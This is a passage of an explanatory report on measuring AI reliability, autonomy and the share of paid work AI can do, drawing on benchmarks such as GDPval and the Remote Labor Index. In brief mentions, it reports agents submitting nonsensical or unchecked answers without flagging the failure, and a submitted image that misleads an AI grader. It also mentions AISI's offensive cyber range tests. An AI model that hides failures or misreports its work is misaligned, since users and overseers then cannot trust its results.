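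Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about a third of comparisons. The stronger sign of progress is that the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it.

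Showing that a model is *not* dangerous is harder. Opus 4.6 didn't finish The Last Ones in ten attempts, but a model with a 25% chance per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%, a tester would need 42 attempts with no successes. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and models were still making progress when they reached the limit. A model that fails within the limit might succeed with more tokens, so a criterion for ruling out danger has to state the token limit as well as the number of attempts.

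### What people manage

Skilled people would fail a test with a 99% pass mark, even on tasks that take seconds. The skilled professionals whom Kwa and colleagues paid to attempt the longer tasks succeeded on 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. METR's staff attempted the shortest tasks, which take seconds and include questions such as which file is most likely to contain a password. They succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, even after the researchers had removed the questions that more than one person got wrong.

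These figures probably understate what people can do, because METR's pay scheme rewarded quitting early and some contractors lacked the right expertise. Someone with a week to fix a bug in their own company's software, and a boss who expects it fixed, will succeed more often.

One response is to replace the fixed success rate with the rate people achieve on tasks of the same length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human professionals. This is fairer than requiring 99% from a machine where people manage 51%, and it makes the pass mark depend on which people are chosen for comparison. On this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

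The measure depends on where two curves cross, so if both fall gently, a small change in either can move the result a very long way. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is named after one such result, equal to roughly 845,000 years. In the same analysis, the figure for Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's professionals on the longest tasks. Using human performance as the bar is a good idea, but it needs much better data on people than METR has.

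People and AI systems also fail differently. A contractor who gives up tells the employer that the work isn't done. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model, they attributed half to premature abandonment, in which the agent submits a nonsensical answer or a solution it hasn't checked. A worker who reports failures can therefore be worth much more than one with the same success rate whose failures somebody else has to find.

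### The cost of checking and retrying

Whether a user can accept a low success rate depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person *H* minutes, an attempt by the agent costs the equivalent of *a* minutes of the person's pay, and checking the result takes the person *c* minutes. If the check fails, the person does the task by hand. Trying the agent first is cheaper on average when *a* + *c* is less than *p* × *H*, where *p* is the agent's success rate, so the break-even success rate is (*a* + *c*)/*H*. Retrying until an attempt passes has the same break-even rate if attempts are independent.

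Kwa and colleagues had models fix problems in METR's own code, and its maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt. Over 80% of successful agent runs on the study's main tasks cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay for the same work. If a run costs a tenth of that pay, using an agent for a 20-minute fix breaks even at a success rate of 28%. A five-minute fix requires 80%, because review alone takes 3.5 minutes.

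A 50% success rate can be very useful on long tasks with quick checks and useless on short ones. But long tasks don't always have quick checks. A program can confirm in seconds that a piece of software runs 30 times faster, while a reviewer may need hours to find the flaw in a long report. Retrying also helps much more when a system fails at random than when it consistently fails at particular tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-5 never completed some tasks near its time horizon, and a user who kept retrying those would have paid for more attempts without getting a success.

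Missed errors raise the required success rate further. Suppose the reviewer of the 20-minute fix catches nine out of ten bad results, and each one that gets through takes eight hours to repair. At a 50% success rate, these repairs take an average of 24 minutes per task, longer than doing the work by hand. At 90%, they take just under five minutes. As the harm from a missed error grows, the break-even rate approaches 100%, and the agent's reliability matters more than the user's ability to check its work.

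### Relying on an agent without checking

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can catch its mistakes, but a customer-service agent that issues refunds has no such reviewer. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous system." The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of tasks. An agent that handles 50 requests a day with a 99% success rate has a 61% chance of getting through a day without a mistake. With a 90% success rate, the chance is about one in 200.

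An agent with a 90% success rate could be given more autonomy if it could identify its doubtful results, since a person could then check only those. Rabanser and colleagues test two parts of this ability by asking each agent, after it finishes, how confident it is. The first is calibration, which means that an agent reporting 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide what to check. The second is discrimination, which means that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination has improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors.

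Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, but not always. METR (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that, on a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a model's success rate had no correlation with the price of the job, which should roughly reflect the hours of work. On such tasks, splitting the work into smaller jobs might not make the agent more reliable.

The success rate also treats all failures alike, so a wrongly formatted answer counts the same as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore record broken rules and the severity of the harm separately. They found that recent models break fewer rules and that serious violations are rare. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common kind of failure. They leave these results out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time would still have an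 excellent average.

That overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness to changes in conditions, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose much faster. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one harness each, and to models older than GPT-6 Astra. The score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant ones, so the rate of improvement may depend heavily on the kind of work. Still, a rise in a model's 50% time horizon is weak evidence that it has become safer to run unsupervised.

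Industries where failure can kill people require much higher success rates. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, by the same arithmetic as for the 99% claim. No manufacturer can do that before selling an aircraft, so engineers also have to analyse how each part could fail and what would follow. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of potential failures this way. Nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates, so a claim that one is reliable enough to work unsupervised depends mostly on counting how many test runs succeed.

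## Testing for the share of paid work a system can do

OpenAI's definition of AGI, in the charter that the company published in 2018, covers an enormous set of tasks: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check whether a system fits it, a tester needs four things that the charter leaves out:

- A list of the work. It might cover every paid job or only those that people do on a computer.
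- Weights, because an activity that fills half the working week matters more than one that takes ten minutes.
- A quality standard. The system might have to beat an average worker, match an experienced one, or produce something a client would pay for.
- A reading of "most", such as more than half of all working hours, or more than half of the work in each occupation.

A tester can calculate a system's task share, which is the proportion of paid work it can do to a stated standard, with the work weighted in a stated way.

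### The arithmetic of a task share

The formula is a weighted average:

task share = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w* is the weight of a task, and *s* is 1 if the system meets the standard on that task and 0 if it doesn't.

A hypothetical property manager works 40 hours a week. Inspecting buildings takes 16 hours, negotiating with tenants and contractors takes 10, bookkeeping 6, writing listings and letters 5, and scheduling 3. A system that can do the last three tasks covers 60% of the tasks but only 14 of the 40 hours, or 35%. If "most" means more than half, the system passes when the tester counts tasks but fails when the tester counts hours.

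The tester can also replace the ones and zeros with success rates. If the system succeeds on 90% of the bookkeeping, 80% of the writing and 50% of the scheduling, its share of the hours falls to 27%.

Comparing occupations also requires choosing whether to weight them by hours or by wages, since an hour of a surgeon's work costs far more than a cashier's. Weighting by total wages is the natural reading of "economically valuable", though it gives no weight to unpaid work such as bringing up one's own children. Data on the hours spent on each task are also hard to get. O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists the tasks in each job and rates them for frequency, importance and relevance. OpenAI's researchers averaged those ratings to weight tasks when choosing occupations to test, but the average doesn't measure time. If the property manager's five tasks had similar ratings,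 the result would again be close to 60%.

Weights also go out of date. If the manager hands over the three tasks and spends the 14 free hours on more inspections and negotiations, a new survey of the job would find only two tasks, neither of which the system can do. The system's task share would drop from 35% to zero even though the system had not changed. The tester therefore has to use weights from a date before the system was in wide use.

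### GDPval: blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, they chose the highest-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the work, by the O\*NET weights, is digital. That gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

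People from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical-equipment customer, and another is to write a private investigator's report on an insurance claim. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

To grade the results, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a person. A single comparison takes over an hour. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, the best model in the 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

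That 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, and it isn't obvious how to count the ties. If two equally skilled people tied on 14% of tasks, each would win or tie 57% of the time, so a win-or-tie rate just above 50% doesn't show that a model is better than a professional. Counting only wins seems to fit the charter's word "outperform" better. A cheaper version of the same model, at its "xhigh" setting, won 50% and tied 21%, so it matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks but outperformed them on only half.

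The 220 public tasks include five from every occupation, however much its workers earn in total, so the score isn't a wage-weighted share of tasks. The score also depends heavily on who is grading, as two human experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time. Graders could often have recognised a model from its style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the comparison wasn't perfectly blind.

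Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that rely on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task also comes with its full context, whereas in a real job, finding out what the boss wants is often a large part of the work. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where the data was and what format to use.

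Even a perfect score wouldn't establish the charter's claim. US workers earn well over $10 trillion a year, so the 44 occupations account for less than a third of all wages, and the test leaves out many of the tasks in those occupations. A tester could make the claim defensible by limiting it to digital work, but should state that limit.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test made from 240 projects that people had already been paid to do. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and adding some projects from elsewhere. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and music. On average they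 took a person 29 hours and cost $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

Three human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. Agents delivered corrupted files, or eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

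Mazeika and colleagues also weighted the results by money, since every project has a price. Manus completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half its automation rate. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

The paper reports that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers also audited the judgments, which gives better evidence. They checked every project that the judges had passed, and re-examined 50 random projects without finding any that the judges had wrongly failed.

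Mazeika and colleagues left tutoring, team projects and anything else that requires dealing with a client out of the test, which probably makes it easier than freelance work as a whole. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, which makes the test harder. Suppose, with invented weights, that the tested kinds of project make up 70% of freelance work by value, writing 10% and client-facing work 20%. A system that scores 15.8% on the tested kinds, 90% on writing and zero on client-facing work would have a task share of 20%.

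#### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier score for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run, according to the Chinese press report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

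Some of the improvement comes from the testing conditions. The first agents typically had an hour per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which is close to the $200 that the median project cost a client. The newer conditions are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but the change makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

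The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. It tuned the AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the human figures, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model. A judge that can't operate the 3D software will miss the mismatch. AI graders may therefore be good enough to judge which model is better, but not to estimate what share of projects a client would accept.

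### AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam

Human grading is slow and expensive, so two newer tests use tasks whose results ordinary software can check. For *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) drew on workflows at their company, Zapier, which connects business applications. A task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to find out how to use each one, follow the company's rules and ignore misleading records. The software checks only whether the right data ended up in the right systems.

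The public version has 600 tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. According to *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on training agents for such work, an agent gets up to 50 responses per task, and the official score is the share of tasks it completes strictly on its first attempt. In April 2026, the best models scored below 10%. In September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which the AGI Society includes in its review of the evidence.

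*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a much wider range of work, with over 1,000 tasks in 55 non-physical fields that more than 250 industry experts helped write. On the hardest group of tasks, the average full-pass rate was below 1% in June 2026. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on 122 public tasks, which include parsing a company's annual filing and laying out a circuit board. As of late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by fully passing 45.9% of them, and Astra passed 42.6%. The difference is four tasks, which is too few to say which model is better. The rise from below 1% to 45.9% doesn't measure progress, because the first figure is an average over many systems on the hardest tasks and the second is the best result on a different set.

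Astra's score rises to 73.1% with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on the work. A half-built financial model can still be useful because someone can finish it, but a payment to the wrong account is worse than no payment. OpenAI reports a third figure for Astra on this benchmark, 59.3%. Differences in the tasks, the harness or the scoring could explain the gap.

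The 122 tasks aren't a representative sample of work in the economy. Business and finance, computing, and health have 19 tasks each, and physical sciences has 14, but law has only two and social sciences one. The overall pass rate would change if testers weighted the fields by wages. Two tasks are also too few to estimate a success rate for lawyers' work.

For both scores, software checks each result against a set answer, so a pass shows that the system did the task but not that it outperformed people. Astra would already be ahead of skilled workers if they would fully pass only 40% of the same tasks in the same conditions, but far behind if they would pass 95%.

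### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on another

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, both in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index in early 2026 and 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, consulting and corporate law by the company Mercor. These are the five tests side by side:

| Test | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | Recent score |
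|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals wrote them from experience | A professional rates the work at least as good as a person's | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professionals wrote them, and reviewers made them harder | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Patterns from real business workflows | Software finds the right data in every system | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
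| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Industry experts helped to write them | Software finds the task fully complete | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Most of three judges think a client would accept the work and that it is at least as good as a person's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Project length doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap between the two benchmarks' results, even though Remote Labor Index projects take a person about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the hours a person needed. The Center for AI Safety concludes that METR's time-horizon method doesn't work on Remote Labor Index projects. Current models can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person transcribes quickly,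 yet they can finish in minutes some coding projects that take a person hours.

The kind of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks call for research and writing, and the results are mainly documents, spreadsheets and slides. Remote Labor Index tasks mostly call for visual or audio work, partly because the judges view everything in a web browser. Brand and Burnham point out that AI systems are generally weaker at such work than at text, and that the agents' tools made it harder still. Some standard design programs don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so they had to use less capable software.

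The tests also give agents different amounts of help. GDPval supplies only the files the agent needs, while APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects from other clients. AutomationBench leaves the agent to discover how each application works. These obstacles don't affect how long the task would take a person who already knows the office, but they can easily cause an agent to fail.

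Finally, tests differ in how strictly they are graded. A grader may prefer the AI's report to a person's even if both contain mistakes, whereas on AutomationBench one wrong record fails the whole task. So a system could often produce better work than a typical professional and still fail most tasks under an all-or-nothing rule.

Given these differences, none of the scores measures the share of paid work AI can do. That would require a random sample of paid work, but each test selects tasks that are easy to collect, easy to grade or hard for current models. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores rise. But because the tasks are self-contained, they think even a perfect score would mean that people delegate and check more of their work, not that AI does the whole job.

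### From capability to substitution

A system that can do a task doesn't necessarily replace the person who does it, because somebody still has to check the result and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of this for GDPval. A professional takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times less than the professional. If the professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't better than human work, the expected time in minutes is

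4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360

The 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to a time saving of about 11%. GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, would have made professionals slower. The estimate is somewhat biased against the AI, because it assumes that a person's own work needs no review and that any losing result is useless. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". But they rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the estimate leaves out the consequences of such mistakes.

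The remaining tasks in a job also limit how much output can rise. If the invented system took over 14 hours of the property manager's work and did it perfectly, the other 26 hours would still need a person, so one manager could look after at most 40/26, or about 1.54, times as many buildings. If checking the system's work took 27% of the 14 hours, as on GDPval, the limit would fall to about 1.34 times.

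Software development seems to show a similar pattern on a large scale. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Programmers have to decide what to build, review it and put it into use, and users have limited interest in new programs. Measuring AI's share of the work by the amount of code written would greatly overestimate what it adds to the finished product.

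#### Coverage measured from use

Anthropic looks at what people already do with its Claude models instead of writing test tasks. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations from November 2025 to O\*NET tasks and estimated how often Claude succeeded at each task. It then calculated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, weighting the tasks by success rate and by their importance in the job. Claude covered large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database architecture. The method is close to the one behind the property manager's 27%, which counted success rates as well as hours.

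This measure has the advantage of using real problems that people brought to Claude, with their missing context. But people tend to bring tasks that they expect Claude to handle, so the success rates probably overstate how well it would do on other tasks. Claude also estimated its own success, by answering questions about anonymised transcripts. A task that nobody has tried counts as uncovered even if Claude could do it. Coverage therefore doesn't cleanly measure capability or show how much work AI has taken over.

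Anthropic also considered how jobs would change if people stopped doing the tasks that Claude does. Property managers would have a more skilled job, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Travel agents would lose complicated planning and keep ticket sales, so the same task share can make one job more skilled and another less skilled.

#### Freelance work after AI

Direct evidence of substitution has to come from the labour market, and freelance work is a good place to look because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese press report, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects by the data firm Vollna. In 2025, postings fell 32% for writing and 20% for translation. Upwork has also acknowledged that AI is hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The fall in writing fits the judgment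 of Mazeika and colleagues, who left that category out because AI could already do much of it.

The fall in postings doesn't prove that AI took the work. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including some in which AI systems were still failing most projects, so something other than AI capability may have contributed. Demand can also shift instead of disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI contracts rose by 90% in a year, while the average income from each fell by 13%.

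A claim under the charter should rest on capability and not on these trends. Companies can be slow to adopt a system that outperforms their staff, or can replace staff with a cheaper system that does worse work.

### One hundred billion dollars of profit

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used a much simpler economic criterion, which treated AGI as reached once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Like Suleyman's money-making test, this criterion is easy to verify, and nobody can pass it by training on the test questions. It also reflects reliability, since customers tend to stop paying for a system that doesn't work.

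But profit is a poor measure of how much work a system can do. The 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year. A system that did 5% of that work at human prices and kept two-thirds of the revenue as profit would make $100 billion in one year, passing the test without doing anywhere near "most" of the work. A narrow product could also pass, as the iPhone example in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper suggests.

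The test can also fail a system that should pass. If several companies had equally good systems, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them. Clients paid $143,991 for the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. Running an AI system on all of them at $50 each, the usual budget for the AI runs, would cost $12,000. If prices fell to about that level, a system that could do every project might bring its developer almost no profit, with clients keeping most of the gain.

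The word "able" brings back the uncertainty that the $100 billion figure was meant to remove. If the system must already have earned the profits, the verdict could come years after it was built. If it only has to be capable of earning them, somebody must forecast its sales, costs and competition. The figure could make sense in a contract as the point at which investors have earned enough, but it doesn't identify a level of capability.

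### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress would be the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. The AGI Society lists the employment test among the proposals for testing general intelligence.

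Nilsson's test is close to the charter's definition but much stricter, because it counts whole jobs. The system that does 35% of the property manager's hours gets no credit for that job, and if it could do 90% of the hours in every occupation but always missed one essential task, its score would still be zero. This is a better guide to whether an employer could do without a person, and it avoids giving credit for fragments of work that are useless on their own. But it would not show most of the progress toward doing whole jobs, including changes big enough to transform how people spend their week.

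The test has to define what counts as doing a job acceptably, and for whom. Customers may accept a worse translation for a hundredth of the price. The test also has to account for jobs that change. If an employer gives a property manager's bookkeeping to an AI system, the manager's job becomes inspection and negotiation, and a system that could have done the old job may fail at the new one. Mazeika and colleagues cite the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the other work they moved into. They think a system that could automate all current remote work, without being fitted to those particular tasks, would probably have the general skills to automate new jobs too.

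Testers using a task-share criterion could fix the list of work and its weights in advance, then include some occupations that the developer has never seen and give the system the training that a new employee would get. A system that did well on the known jobs but badly on the new ones would have a high task share but a weak claim to general intelligence.

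## Measuring autonomy by how much help the user gives

Time horizons, success rates and task shares can't show how autonomous an agent is if its developer can set its autonomy separately from its abilities. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), a user study, illustrates this with three versions of an agent that writes messages for its user. One needed the user's approval or edits before it sent anything, one worked alone except on critical decisions, and one sent everything while the user could only watch. All three would presumably score the same on a test of how well the agent writes.

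Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks anyway. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for example, defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of tasks that it completes above a chosen success rate. This measure is useful, much like a time horizon based on complexity instead of hours, but it can't distinguish the three message-writers. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much user involvement an agent needs to succeed.

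### Adding help until the agent passes

In their assisted evaluation, the agent has a standby user, either a person or another AI system, who helps on request and logs every contribution. The test starts with no help and adds more in each round:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark *T*, it is at Level 5, where the user only observes.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4.
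3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at Level 3.
4. In later rounds, the user shares the work (Level 2) and finally directs it (Level 1).
5. Once the agent reaches *T*, the tester compares the log with the descriptions of the five user roles and assigns a level.

An agent at Level 1 needs all five rounds, so the paper suggests starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

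Suppose an agent attempts 20 office tasks, with these invented results:

| Help from the user | Tasks passed | Success rate | Level if the agent reaches *T* here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 55% | 5 |
| Approvals | 14 | 70% | 4 |
| Approvals and advice | 17 | 85% | 3 |

The agent is at Level 3 if the pass mark *T* is 80%, Level 4 if *T* is 70%, and Level 5 if *T* is 55%. Lowering the pass mark therefore makes the agent look more autonomous. At 55%, the tester would give the highest level to an agent that fails nine out of 20 tasks when nobody is there to notice the failures.

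*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) suggests fixing this by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. With pass marks of 80% for Level 3, 90% for Level 4 and 95% for Level 5, the example agent would be at Level 3. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy.

#### One threshold, two readings

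The example assumes that *T* applies to the whole set of tasks. But Feng and colleagues also write that the agent must achieve "at least *T* on all main tasks", which could mean that it has to reach *T* on each task separately, over repeated attempts. On that reading, if the agent always fails the three remaining tasks even with advice, it can't be at Level 3 for any *T* above zero, and always failing just one of them would be enough to rule it out.

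The set-wide reading seems more practical, but it doesn't show which tasks need help. If the agent also passes with help every task it passed alone, then 11 tasks are at Level 5, three are at Level 4, three are at Level 3 and three need more help. An employer could use this breakdown to delegate the 11 and supervise the rest.

A smaller ambiguity is whether the agent must exceed *T* or only equal it, since the paper uses both wordings. The example agent scores exactly 70% with approvals, so if *T* were 70% and the agent had to exceed it, the agent would drop to Level 3.

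#### Help or luck?

With only 20 tasks, chance could easily change the level. Fourteen passes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Repeated attempts also raise the score without any help. If the tester re-ran only the nine tasks that the agent failed alone, and the agent had a 30% chance of passing each, it would pass 2.7 more on average, which is nearly the whole gain attributed to approvals in the table. The tester should run every task several times in every round, including the round with no user, so that extra attempts don't count as help.

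### The standby user affects the result

No published study seems to have run all the rounds of an assisted evaluation. The closest is *Magentic-UI* (2025), which tested a Microsoft agent of the same name that browses the web and runs code. The agent attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, first alone and then with two kinds of simulated user. Both users were language models without tools. They commented on the agent's plan, answered its requests for help, and supplied a final answer if the agent gave none.

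| Condition | Success rate | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | n/a |
| User with a more capable model than the agent's | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with the agent's own model and notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

With a pass mark of 50%, the agent would have passed with the informed user and failed with the more capable one. The level therefore depends on the user as well as the agent. A tester could reduce this dependence by specifying what the user knows, just as a criterion specifies a reference class.

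Some of the help was closer to doing the agent's work for it. The informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162, while the agent's total gain over working alone was 35 tasks. If most of those answers were right, the user produced most of the gain. The researchers had told this user not to give away answers, but it did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent answered for itself. However, they regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time.

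The experiment doesn't place the agent on the five-level scale, because each simulated user mixed several kinds of help. To place it, a tester would have to add approvals, advice and shared work separately. GAIA would also be a poor choice for testing approvals, because approving or rejecting an action can't supply a missing fact. Approvals help only if the tasks include actions to approve, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

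The same problem arises at Level 1. The user directs the work and can do much of it, so almost any program would reach *T* with a good enough user.

#### Approvals that nobody thinks about

Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI in person. One noticed that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but accepted the result, saying "I'm just gonna trust it." If users approve whatever the agent proposes, an agent nominally at Level 4 is effectively at Level 5.

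*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for evidence that human approvals work, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Testers can also mix seriously wrong proposals with ordinary ones to see whether reviewers catch them, while blocking the actions so that nobody is harmed. Assisted evaluations need the same check, because an agent could get a Level 4 rating with a careful standby user that it wouldn't get with its real, hurried users.

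### Inspecting the code

A tester can avoid simulated users altogether by reading the software that controls the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated applications as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

- Actions: whether the agent can only talk, use specific tools, or run any code.
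- Environment: how far the software confines the agent, for example inside a container that protects the host computer.
- Orchestration: whether the exchanges between its component agents follow a fixed sequence, have a limit, or can continue indefinitely.
- Human in the loop: whether it consults the user always, only about when to stop, or never.
- Observability: whether users get a dashboard or explanations, developers get logs, or nobody gets a record.

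Much of a system's autonomy is visible in a few settings. For example, AutoGen has one parameter for human input, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", and another for whether code runs in a container.

Three researchers rated ten applications. Seven got the higher autonomy rating for human involvement, and eight got it for actions. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

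Code inspection is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent. It suits the view that autonomy is a design choice, because it examines the design. But a setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" ask for input may carry on after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. One component of an application may also consult the user while others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues point out that the setting doesn't show whether an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that seeks it after trying several search tools. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how the user and agent interact.

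The five attributes also cover more than autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense. Actions and environment determine how much an agent can affect, while the other three concern oversight. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses reversibility to illustrate the difference between effect and oversight. The agent's design determines whether a person must approve a deletion, while the tool determines whether anyone can undo it. A program with dangerous tools and a strict approval step would get mixed ratings on Cihon and colleagues' attributes but would have low autonomy on the five-level ladder.

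### Scoring the interaction log

A third method counts what happens while the agent works. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, define two rates for agents that manage supply chains. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself instead of receiving from someone else. The consultation rate, CR, is the share of tasks on which it consulted somebody. The autonomy score combines them:

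AS = *w*₁ × IR + *w*₂ × (1 − CR)

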